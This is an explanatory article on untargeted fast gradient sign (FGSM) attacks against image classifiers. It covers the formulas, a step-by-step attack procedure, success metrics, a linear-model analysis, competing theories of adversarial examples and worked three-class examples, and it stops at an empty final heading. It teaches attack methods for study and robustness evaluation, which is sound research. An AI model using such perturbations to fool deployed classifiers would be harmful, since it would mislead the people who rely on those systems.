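# Untargeted gradient sign attacks on classifiers

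## What an untargeted one-step attack does

An untargeted gradient sign attack tries to make a classifier give any wrong label to an input it labels correctly. The attacker moves every number in the input up or down by the same small amount, and a single gradient calculation determines each direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In their famous example, GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for a person to see.

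The method began as a faster replacement for an earlier one. A year before, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had found such inputs and named them adversarial examples. They used an optimisation algorithm (L-BFGS) to search for a wrongly labelled image as close as possible to the original, and reran it with different weights on closeness. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to train networks on adversarial examples, which requires new ones throughout training, and L-BFGS was too slow for that.

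### From a list of numbers to a label

A classifier takes a list of numbers, x, and returns one label from a fixed set. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, running from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink). A colour image has three numbers per pixel. A neural network uses x to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

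In that example, the first class leads the second by 1 and the third by 2. These leads are its margins, and the label changes when any of them falls below zero. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest logit. To change the label, an attack has to move the input across this boundary, and an untargeted attack can cross it anywhere.

The attack works on the loss, the number that training tries to make small. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss,

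L(x, y) = −ln(probability that the model gives to class y),

where y is the true label. A probability of 0.67 gives a loss of about 0.41, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. Raising this loss lowers the probability of the true class, which is related to flipping the label but is a different thing. As long as the true class holds more than half of the probability, no rival can overtake it, so a loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means that the attack has failed. In a ten-class model a loss above ln 10 (about 2.30) means that it has worked, because the true class then holds less than a tenth and some other class must hold more. Between those two values the outcome depends on how the rest of the probability is spread among the rivals.

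### The gradient and the two formulas

Training a network relies on backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and uses backpropagation to calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each *input* value. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* that the same algorithm serves both purposes. The attacker's result, written ∇ₓL, has one entry for each input value. For an MNIST image it has 784 entries, and a positive entry means that adding a little ink to that pixel raises the loss.

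FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The sign function gives +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The perturbation size ε is the most that any single value may change. Pixels with huge and tiny gradients therefore change by the same amount, which increases the loss the most when the loss is close to linear and the only limit is a cap on the change to each value.

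The targeted version starts from a label t that the attacker has chosen in advance, and goes down the loss for that label:

x' = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)).

Both the label and the sign in front of ε have changed. If an attacker changes the label but forgets the sign, the step pushes the input away from the target class. Papers differ on which formula they call FGSM. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses the name only for the untargeted formula and calls the targeted one a "one-step target class method". *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the targeted formula under the name of the fast gradient sign method. Here FGSM always means the untargeted formula.

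Carlini and Wagner leave untargeted attacks out of their study because they consider them strictly less powerful than targeted ones. They describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, and often less accurate, substitute for running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the closest result. With ten classes, that would take nine gradients, while untargeted FGSM takes one. However, the attacker can't control which wrong class the classifier outputs.

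### Step by step

*Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, gives working code for the whole procedure. The code processes each test image as follows.

1. Pass the image through the network and read off the label. If the label is already wrong, leave the image alone and count it as an error.
2. Compute the loss for the true label.
3. Backpropagate to the input to get the gradient.
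4. Take the sign of every entry, multiply by ε and add the result to the image.
5. Clip the image to the valid range, so that any value below 0 becomes 0 and any value above 1 becomes 1.
6. Pass the changed image through the network. The attack has succeeded if the label is now wrong.

Four invented pixels, with ε = 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, show what steps 4 and 5 do:

| Original value | Gradient | Step | Before clipping | After clipping |
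|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.8 | +0.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.98 | +0.001 | +0.1 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | −2.5 | −0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.03 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.07 | 0.00 |

Without clipping, the second and fourth pixels would hold values that no image file can store. Clipping can only make a change smaller, so the change never exceeds the cap. It slightly weakens the attack where pixels are already at an end of the range, as most MNIST pixels are.

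It is easy to add the step on the wrong scale. The tutorial's network takes normalised pixel values, which the program computes by subtracting 0.1307 from the original 0 to 1 values and dividing by 0.3081. Inkawhich's code converts the image back to the 0 to 1 scale before adding the step. Adding a step of 0.25 to the normalised values would have changed each pixel by only 0.077 on the original scale, and the network would have looked much more robust than it is. The signs of the gradient are the same on both scales because dividing by a positive number does not change them.

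### What the attacker needs, and what the cap allows

An attacker normally needs the network's architecture and weights to compute the gradient, so this is usually called a white-box attack. Someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs can't compute the gradient directly, but may be able to compute the step on a different network and hope that it also works on the original.

The other assumption is the cap. The standard way to measure it is the max norm, the largest change to any single value:

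‖x' − x‖∞ = max(|x'₁ − x₁|, …, |x'ₙ − xₙ|).

In the table, the four changes after clipping have sizes 0.10, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.03, so the max norm is 0.10. It would still be 0.10 if only the first pixel had changed. Euclidean distance adds up contributions from all the pixels, and for these four changes it is about 0.15. A full step of 0.25 on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has a max norm of 0.25 but a Euclidean distance of 0.25 × √784 = 7. Mean squared error per input value, a third common measure of distortion, is ε² when every value moves by the full ε.

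The meaning of ε depends on the scale of the pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 255, so the largest ε in most of their tests, 16, is about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 on MNIST, which is about 64 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Goodfellow and colleagues justify the cap by arguing that an 8-bit image discards all information finer than 1/255 of its range, so a sensible classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. Their MNIST step of 0.25 is about 64 times larger. They defend it on separate grounds: MNIST pixels are close to being either ink or no ink, and people can read the altered digits without difficulty. Inkawhich also finds the digits legible to a person, although the perturbations start to show at ε = 0.15 and are quite evident at 0.3. So on MNIST the cap guarantees, at best, that the right answer has not changed,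 even though the attack may be visible. Carlini and Wagner, who also use the max norm, say that no distance measure captures human perception perfectly.

### The full step and the smallest step that works

Plain FGSM always takes the full step, without checking whether a shorter one would be enough. Suppose a classifier's score for the digit 4 is 3 higher than its score for the nearest rival, and this margin shrinks by 20 for each unit of ε. The label flips just past ε = 0.15, but an attacker who has set ε to 0.25 still takes the full step and ends with a margin of −2. Carlini and Wagner stress that the method was designed for speed rather than for finding minimal perturbations.

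An attacker who only wants a wrong label may lose little by taking too large a step. Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε along the FGSM direction for one MNIST image of a 4 and plotted all ten logits of an ordinary trained network. The logits followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε. This result covers only one image and one network, but it fits their view that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than small pockets.

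To measure how close an input lies to the boundary, it is better to search along the step's direction for the smallest ε that flips the label than to take the full step. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) presents a Python toolbox built on the idea that the size of the smallest successful perturbation is the most comparable measure of robustness. According to the documentation for version 2.3, *Gradient-based attacks*, its version of FGSM raises the step size gradually until the label is wrong, trying by default 1,000 sizes between 0 and 1. In the example above, it would stop at about 0.151. The search computes the gradient only once, but it can take up to 1,000 further passes through the network to check the label.

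Version 3 of the toolbox dropped this behaviour. The guide *Adding Adversarial Attacks* gives FGSM as an example of an attack that works within a fixed ε, and Foolbox now lists only one option for it, a random starting point. Two results that cite "Foolbox FGSM" may therefore come from different procedures, so Rauber and colleagues were right to ask users to report the version number.

A fixed step shows only whether each input flips at that step size, while the search gives the distance at which it flips. The number of inputs that the search flips at or below a given ε is never lower than the number fooled by a fixed step of that size, apart from inputs that flip only between two of the sizes tried. It can be higher, because an input may flip at a small ε and return to its original class at a larger one.

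The distance found by the search is the shortest along only one line. Xu and colleagues define the minimal perturbation as the smallest change in any direction that produces a wrong label, and another direction may well have a shorter route to the boundary. Rauber and colleagues consider the true minimum close to impossible to find in practice, and they advise running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation found.

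### Counting successes

Papers commonly measure an attack in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack that the classifier gets wrong afterward. Adversarial accuracy is the share of *all* test inputs that the classifier gets right after the attack.

The relation between them takes one line. Let a classifier have clean accuracy a on N test inputs, so that it gets aN of them right, and let the attack have success rate s. Of those aN inputs, aN(1 − s) stay right. If no input that was wrong at the start becomes right, these are the only correct ones left, and dividing by N gives

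adversarial accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate).

Inkawhich's procedure meets the condition by design, since step 1 counts every initial mistake as an error for good. His MNIST network gets 9,873 of 10,000 images right before the attack. At ε = 0.25 it gets 3,254 right, so the attack has fooled 6,619 of the 9,873, a success rate of 67.0%, and 0.9873 × (1 − 0.670) gives back the accuracy of about 32.5%. The same sum works at every step size he tried:

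| ε (0 to 1 scale) | Adversarial accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.10 | 90.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.15 | 77.9% | 21.1% |
| 0.20 | 55.8% | 43.5% |
| 0.25 | 32.5% | 67.0% |
| 0.30 | 16.5% | 83.2% |

The condition can fail when an experimenter attacks every input, including those the classifier already gets wrong. A perturbation may then accidentally push a misclassified image into its correct class. If this happens to a share r of the initial mistakes, adversarial accuracy gains an extra (1 − a) × r. This gain could be at most 1.3 percentage points for Inkawhich's network, but could in principle reach 20 points for a classifier with 80% clean accuracy.

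Many papers report a third figure, the error rate on adversarial inputs, which is 1 minus the adversarial accuracy. It includes mistakes that the classifier made without the attack. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker doesn't need to change the input in the other 20% of cases. For such a classifier, an error rate of 68% and an attack success rate of 60% describe the same result if the inputs it originally misclassified stay misclassified after the attack.

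## Telling 3s from 7s: a case where one step is optimal

FGSM treats a classifier as if its scores changed in straight lines as the input moves. For logistic regression this is exactly true, so Goodfellow and colleagues used it as their simplest example, training a model to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. The model gives each pixel one weight and computes a single score:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b,

where b is a constant. Let a positive score mean 3 and a negative score mean 7. The probability of a 3 is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 4 gives 0.98. The score is also the margin of 3 over 7.

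### Why no other step does better

Take an image of a 3 with a positive score. The attacker adds a change δᵢ to each pixel, of at most ε in either direction, and the score changes by

w₁δ₁ + … + w₇₈₄δ₇₈₄.

Each pixel contributes its own term, and the choice for one pixel doesn't restrict the choice for any other. The lowest possible value of wᵢδᵢ is −ε|wᵢ|. The attacker gets it by lowering the pixel by ε if its weight is positive and raising it by ε if its weight is negative. Doing this for every pixel produces the largest possible drop in the score:

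largest drop = ε(|w₁| + … + |w₇₈₄|) = ε‖w‖₁.

MIT's *Lecture 11*, a set of course notes, derives the same quantity for linear models in general.

FGSM makes exactly this change. The loss for the label 3 is ln(1 + e^(−s)), and its gradient with respect to the pixels is −(1 − p)w, where p is the probability of a 3. Since 1 − p is positive, the sign of this gradient is −sign(w). For a 7, it is sign(w). Before clipping, FGSM therefore adds the same pattern of 784 changes to every 3 and the negative of that pattern to every 7.

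The label flips once the drop exceeds the score, so the smallest ε that works is

ε* = s(x) / ‖w‖₁

for a 3, and the same formula with the size of the score for a 7. Clipping does not change which step is best, because each pixel still ends up as far in the harmful direction as the valid range allows, but it can raise the ε that the attacker needs.

With only two classes, any image the classifier stops labelling 3 is labelled 7. The targeted attack lowers the loss for 7, which is ln(1 + e^s) and has the gradient p·w. It does this by subtracting ε·sign(w) from the image, as the untargeted attack does, so both attacks produce the same image.

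### How small changes add up

Suppose each of the 784 weights is either 0.05 or −0.05, and an image of a 3 has a score of 4. The absolute values of the weights add up to 39.2, so the prediction flips just past ε = 4/39.2, or about 0.10. At ε = 0.25 the score falls by 9.8 to −5.8, and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.3%.

If the attacker instead tosses a coin for each pixel to decide whether to add or subtract the same 0.10, the score doesn't move on average, because each change is as likely to lower it as to raise it. The standard deviation of the shift is √784 × 0.05 × 0.102, or about 0.14, so the score will usually stay between 3.7 and 4.3. Both perturbations have the same max norm and Euclidean length, but the FGSM step moves the score 28 times as far as one standard deviation of the random shift, because all 784 of its pixel changes shift the score in the same direction.

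That 28 is the square root of 784. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the FGSM step shifts the score by εmn, while random signs typically shift it by about εm√n. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on the εmn term. Adding inputs increases the possible shift without increasing the max norm, so a tiny change to each input can change a linear model's answer if there are enough inputs.

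This argument assumes that the weights stay the same size as inputs are added. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that weights usually shrink. Networks normally start training with weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. The shift then grows with √n, so quadrupling the number of pixels only doubles it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for a wide range of untrained networks and find the same pattern after ordinary training.

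Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, make the more basic objection that the score also grows with the number of inputs. If we replace each pixel with four copies, give each copy the original weight and quadruple b, then the score and ‖w‖₁ both quadruple, so ε* doesn't change. In their experiments, linear classifiers needed about the same change per pixel on 28 × 28 digits as on digits enlarged to 200 × 200.

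These two results are compatible. In an untrained network, the weights are random and don't line up with the image, so the score stays about the same size while ‖w‖₁ grows with √n. In Tanay and Griffin's trained linear classifiers, the score grows too. The number of inputs explains why a coordinated step is much more powerful than noise of the same size, but how fragile a given classifier is depends on how large its scores are compared with ‖w‖₁.

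### The result, and a sturdier model

Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of the clean 3s and 7s, and 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. The step always lowers this model's score for the true class, so images that were already misclassified stay misclassified, and the attack success rate is 1 − 0.01/0.984, also about 99%. The step is optimal for any linear model with two classes, so FGSM measures such a model's robustness exactly. No other attack within the same cap could cause more errors, however much computation it used.

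The 99% error rate depends on the weights the model learned. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, repeated the experiment with L2 weight decay, a penalty on squared weights during training. They started from weights equal to the average 3 minus the average 7. At the same ε of 0.25, their model got 59% of the altered digits and 4% of the clean digits wrong. FGSM is optimal against this model too, so the 40-point difference reflects greater robustness rather than a weaker attack.

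Shrinking all the weights by the same factor could not have achieved this, because the factor cancels out of ε*. Removing weight helps when it comes from pixels that add to ‖w‖₁ but contribute little to the score, such as those near the edge of the image. FGSM changes these pixels by the full ε even when their weights are almost zero. When Galloway and colleagues used an attack that changed them less, the error rate was almost the same (58.9% against 59.1%) and the average Euclidean distortion fell from 4.57% to 4.00%. The sign step is therefore optimal under a max-norm cap, but not under other measures of distortion such as Euclidean distance.

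Galloway and colleagues reduced the FGSM error rate to 25% with a very strong penalty on the absolute values of the weights, but they don't treat this as a success. They warn that judging models by one error rate at one ε favors those that fit a single type of attack, and they recommend plotting accuracy for several attacks over a range of ε.

### Where the step is only an approximation

A shallow softmax classifier for all ten digits has linear logits, but the gradient of its loss combines the weights of every class, and a single step usually can't be optimal against all nine other classes at once. In a deep network, the effective weight of each pixel also varies as the image changes. FGSM uses only the weights at the starting point, so the optimality proof no longer applies.

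Goodfellow and colleagues tested the step on several such models anyway. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. A radial basis function (RBF) network gives a high score only near patterns it has stored. The MP-DBM is a generative model, which learns what the images look like as well as how to label them. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

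| Model | Data | ε | Error rate after FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| MP-DBM | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

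These are error rates, not attack success rates. The two values of ε are on different scales because the CIFAR-10 preprocessing produces values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a step of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

An ε of only 0.007 was enough to make GoogLeNet label the panda a gibbon. In GoogLeNet's conversion of pixels to real numbers, 0.007 corresponds to one level on the 0 to 255 scale, the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. We can't tell from a single photograph how often a step that small succeeds.

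### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they are too linear. Rectified linear units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Both they and maxout units are built from straight segments because this makes networks easier to train. Engineers also tune networks with curved units to operate mostly where the curve is nearly straight. On this view, many small changes in a direction given by the gradient add up to make a deep network fail, just as they do with the logistic regression.

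The success of FGSM is the main evidence for the linear explanation in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which also tests other explanations. Averaging twelve networks barely helped, though it should have if the problem were quirks of individual networks. Learning to model the images didn't protect the MP-DBM. Training a maxout network on images with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel left its FGSM error rate at 86% to 90%, compared with 17.9% after training on FGSM examples. The RBF network, which is far from linear, still made many mistakes but had almost no confidence in them.

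Goodfellow and colleagues also altered images to fool a maxout network, then compared the wrong labels that different models gave them. When the softmax classifier was also wrong, it gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network when it was wrong. They took this as a sign that the maxout network had learned something close to the softmax classifier, which is linear, but acknowledged that this didn't explain all of the maxout network's mistakes.

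These results support two separate claims, that the decision boundary lies close to ordinary images and that the gradient at the original image still points towards the boundary after a full step. One-step attacks depend on both. Most critics of the linear explanation dispute only its account of why the boundary is close.

Tanay and Griffin built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. Their images were 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. A linear classifier learned weights near 1 for the 5,000 pixels on the right and near 0 for the rest. The boundary lies midway between the classes, so the score of a black image has magnitude 2,500, and ε* is 2,500/5,000 = 0.5. To change the label, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, which would leave a person unsure too. A linear classifier with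 thousands of inputs is therefore not necessarily fragile.

They propose that the boundary is tilted. Real images hardly vary in some directions, and a boundary can lean steeply along one of these and still sort nearly all the images correctly while passing very close to them. In one of their calculations, where the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images. They attribute the tilt to overfitting. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty on large weights turned the classifier's weight vector almost at right angles to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The perturbations then became faint and noisy, like the one that fooled GoogLeNet.

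This explains well how a boundary gets close, and it fits the result of Galloway and colleagues. It also helps explain why a single step succeeds, since a flat, tilted boundary is the easiest kind for a gradient step to cross. Its weak point is the assumption that fragile directions come from overfitting.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network gave it a different, randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they always chose the next class on the list instead of a random one, so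 the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on those images still reached 43.7%.

The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to identify the classes in new images. Ilyas and colleagues call these non-robust features, which predict the label well but can be reversed by a small change. I find this stronger evidence than the tilting experiments for deep networks, because noise learned by overfitting would not help on new images.

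But it doesn't explain every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial inputs exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without using such features, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for.

The cause of adversarial examples is still debated. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In their small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they tested only the effect of robustness training on superposition.

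### Does the gradient stay reliable for a whole step?

None of these accounts of the boundary explains why one gradient is enough to reach it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a proof for convolutional networks with random weights. In outline, with high probability:

1. The network's output is at most a in size, so a drop of more than a changes its sign and therefore the label.
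2. The gradient at the original input has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from that input, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The output therefore falls by at least 2C/3 per unit of distance along a path that follows the gradient downhill. Over a distance of 2a/C, it falls by at least 4a/3, which is enough to flip the label. The paper also proves that a single gradient step of bounded Euclidean length works. This result is close to what Goodfellow and colleagues had in mind, but it applies to untrained networks and to steps along the gradient itself rather than its sign.

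For trained networks, the best support comes from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries. This sum, which plays the same role as ‖w‖₁ in the linear model, predicted almost exactly how vulnerable each network was, regardless of the training method. However, their attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, a fiftieth of the MNIST step of 0.25, and the gradient may not stay reliable over the larger step.

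Iterative attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. On the 3s and 7s, they gain nothing over FGSM because the sign of the gradient never changes, so they end at the same image. On deep networks, they usually do better than a single step. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats this improvement as evidence that the linear explanation is incomplete and that curvature near the image matters. Ilyas and colleagues also accept FGSM's success as support for local linearity, but they note that some adversarial examples violate it and that classifiers that are less linear haven't proved more robust.

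## Three classes worked by hand: how the loss chooses the direction

With two classes there is only one boundary to cross, so a step away from the true class is also a step towards the other class. With three or more, the loss determines which boundary the step approaches, and that boundary may not be the nearest, even when every logit is a linear function of the input.

### A mixture of escape routes

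Let z stand for the logits, y for the true class and mᵢ = z_y − zᵢ for the margin over rival i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(z_y) turns the probability of the true class into 1/(1 + Σe^(−mᵢ)), where the sum runs over the rivals. The cross-entropy loss is therefore

L = ln(1 + Σ e^(−mᵢ)).

If a small change to the input shrinks mᵢ, the loss rises by that shrinkage times e^(−mᵢ)/(1 + Σe^(−mⱼ)). This fraction is pᵢ, the probability of rival i, so

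∇ₓL = Σ pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y).

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) write the same gradient as (−1 + p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ. The two forms agree because 1 − p_y is the total probability of the rivals.

Each ∇(zᵢ − z_y) is the direction in which rival i's logit rises fastest relative to class y's, and FGSM takes the sign of the weighted sum of these gradients. The ratio between two rivals' weights is e raised to the difference between their margins, so a rival that trails by one more logit than another gets about 2.7 times less weight. The weights don't depend on how quickly each margin shrinks as the input changes, so a class can be far behind in logits and still have the nearest boundary.

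### The example

This example uses a linear classifier with four input features and three classes, A, B and C. The input belongs to class A, which leads B by 2 and C by 3.5. The third column of this table lists how much B and C each gain on A when each feature rises by 1.

| Rival | A's lead | Gain on A per unit of each input | Sum of absolute values | ε needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | (1, 1, −1, 1) | 4 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
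| C | 3.5 | (3, −3, 3, 1) | 10 | 3.5/10 = 0.35 |

The last column applies the formula for the 3s and 7s to each rival class separately, ignoring clipping. C has the nearer boundary, although it trails by more.

The softmax gives A a probability of 0.858, B 0.116 and C 0.026. Multiplying each rival's row by its probability and adding the two gives the cross-entropy gradient:

| Input | B's contribution | C's contribution | Gradient | Sign |
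|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.116 | +0.078 | +0.194 | + |
| 2 | +0.116 | −0.078 | +0.038 | + |
| 3 | −0.116 | +0.078 | −0.038 | − |
| 4 | +0.116 | +0.026 | +0.142 | + |

Steps aimed at B and C have opposite signs on inputs 2 and 3. B contributes more to the gradient on both inputs, so the FGSM step has exactly the same signs as a step aimed at B. If C had trailed by 3 instead of 3.5, its weight would have been large enough to reverse both signs, and FGSM would have stepped towards C.

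At ε = 0.4, the outcome is as follows.

| Step | A's lead over B | A's lead over C | Label | Loss for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.5 | A | 0.15 |
| FGSM | 0.4 | 4.3 | A | 0.52 |
| Aimed at C | 2.0 | −0.5 | C | 1.02 |

FGSM fails, but the step aimed at C succeeds. That step also raises the loss for A by more, even though FGSM is the method that tries to raise this loss. The gradient describes only tiny changes, and for those the step towards B raises the loss faster. But C's probability grows exponentially as it catches up, so beyond an ε of about 0.15 the step towards C raises the loss by more, although it changes the label only beyond 0.35. The logits are linear here, so the curvature of the loss is enough to make FGSM choose the worse direction.

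Many small steps from the same starting point would fail too. Each step towards B raises B's probability and lowers C's, so the next gradient points even more towards B. A random starting point could help if C had more weight there.

An input that the classifier labels C is no longer labelled A, so every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. The best untargeted step therefore never needs a larger ε than a targeted one. In this example, the best untargeted step needs an ε just over 0.35, while FGSM, which is also untargeted, needs just over 0.5. This example shows how an untargeted attack can be less accurate, as Carlini and Wagner put it, than trying each wrong class in turn.

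*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same mismatch between loss and label in a classifier's outputs. Suppose a ten-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.101, one rival 0.099 and the other eight 0.1 each. The label is still right, but the loss is 2.29. If the true class instead gets 0.499 and a single rival gets 0.501, the label is wrong, but the loss is only 0.70. An attacker who picks the output with the higher loss therefore picks the one that is still classified correctly, and the attack fails.

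### Other losses, other directions

Kurakin and colleagues tried several alternatives to FGSM that also need only one gradient. The simplest replaces the true label with the model's predicted label. Both methods take the same step on a correctly classified input. On a misclassified input, FGSM pushes further from the right answer, while the predicted-label method pushes away from the current wrong answer and may correct the prediction. Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the predicted label because the perturbation contains no information about the true label beyond the model's prediction. This matters when a network trains on such examples.

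Another of their steps raises the entropy of the prediction, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, to make the model less certain. This changes each rival's weight in the mixture to pᵢ(−ln pᵢ − H), where H is the current entropy. The factor in brackets is larger for less likely classes. In the example, B's weight falls from 4.5 times C's to 2.4 times, which is low enough for the step to go towards C. The step succeeds at ε = 0.4, but only by luck, because maximising the model's uncertainty does not necessarily make its label wrong.

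They also suggest maximising the cross-entropy between the model's full prediction on the original image and its prediction on the altered one. The gradient of that loss is zero at the original image, where the two predictions are equal, so the attacker has to start from a slightly different point.

Two other steps in their comparison lower the loss for a target class. One targets the least likely class and the other targets a random class. Neither uses the true label. In the example, C is the least likely class, so the least-likely-class step works at 0.35, while a random target is as likely to be B, which needs 0.5. The boundary of an unlikely class is usually farther away than C's is here.

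A different family of losses works on the logits directly. The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner made popular in a targeted form, is for untargeted attacks

max zᵢ − z_y,

with the maximum taken over the rivals. It becomes positive exactly when the label becomes wrong, which is not true of cross-entropy at any fixed level. Its gradient puts all the weight on the rival with the highest logit. In the example this is B, so the margin loss produces the same failed step as FGSM. It removes the mixture, but it still ranks rivals by logit rather than by distance.

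Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives in a targeted search for the smallest Euclidean change to MNIST digits. With a random target class and the same method of keeping pixels in range, the average distortion was 4.35 for cross-entropy and 3.47 for the logit margin, both with 100% success. Their search uses a weight to balance the loss against the distance, and they found no single weight for cross-entropy that suited every stage of the search. FGSM has no such weight, so the result applies to it only partly.

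Croce and Hein divide the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

(max zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

They call this the difference of logits ratio. Multiplying every logit by the same number leaves it unchanged, and it is higher when the true class and one rival are nearly tied and the third class is well behind. This can make a single sign step less effective. In the example, the ratio rises if B catches up with A, but also if C falls further behind. The step lowers the first input to reduce C's logit, although raising it would have helped B, and so needs an ε of 1.0. Croce and Hein designed the loss for iterative attacks, which correct this. As A's lead over B shrinks, C's logit has less influence on the gradient, and after the inputs have moved by about 0.18 the signs match those of a step aimed at B.

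### Choosing the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, choose the rival by estimated distance. Their algorithm treats the network as linear around the current input, computes a gradient for every class, and divides each margin by the size of that margin's gradient. For a max-norm cap, the size is the sum of absolute values, so the distance to rival i is

mᵢ / ‖∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y)‖₁.

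The algorithm picks the rival class with the smallest distance and moves the input that far towards it. In the example, the distances are 0.5 and 0.35, so it picks C. This distance is the true minimum for a linear classifier, but for a curved one it is an estimate without a guarantee. If the label has not changed, the algorithm recomputes everything at the new input and repeats. Finally, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarge the total change by 2% so that the input crosses the boundary rather than landing on it.

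| What the step follows | Signs in the example | ε needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for the true or predicted label | + + − + | 0.50 |
| Entropy | + − + + | 0.35 |
| Least likely class | + − + + | 0.35 |
| Random wrong class | either of the above | 0.35 or 0.50 |
| Margin loss | + + − + | 0.50 |
| Difference of logits ratio | − + − + | 1.00 |
| Nearest linearised boundary (DeepFool) | + − + + | 0.35 |

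The better choice takes more computation. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image and FGSM took 80. The average perturbation's Euclidean length was 0.19% of the image's with DeepFool and 4.7% with FGSM. This comparison favors DeepFool because the sign step isn't designed to keep Euclidean length small. It also favors DeepFool because FGSM used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool stopped as soon as each image crossed a boundary.

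Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that on some datasets FGSM never reached 100% misclassification, however large they made ε. This could not happen in a linear classifier without clipping. The step's total effect on the mixture is always positive, so at least one rival must gain on the true class and overtake it as ε grows. Choosing the wrong rival therefore explains why FGSM needs a larger ε, but failure at every ε requires a curved network, clipping or a gradient that the computer has rounded to zero.

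### When confidence erases the gradient

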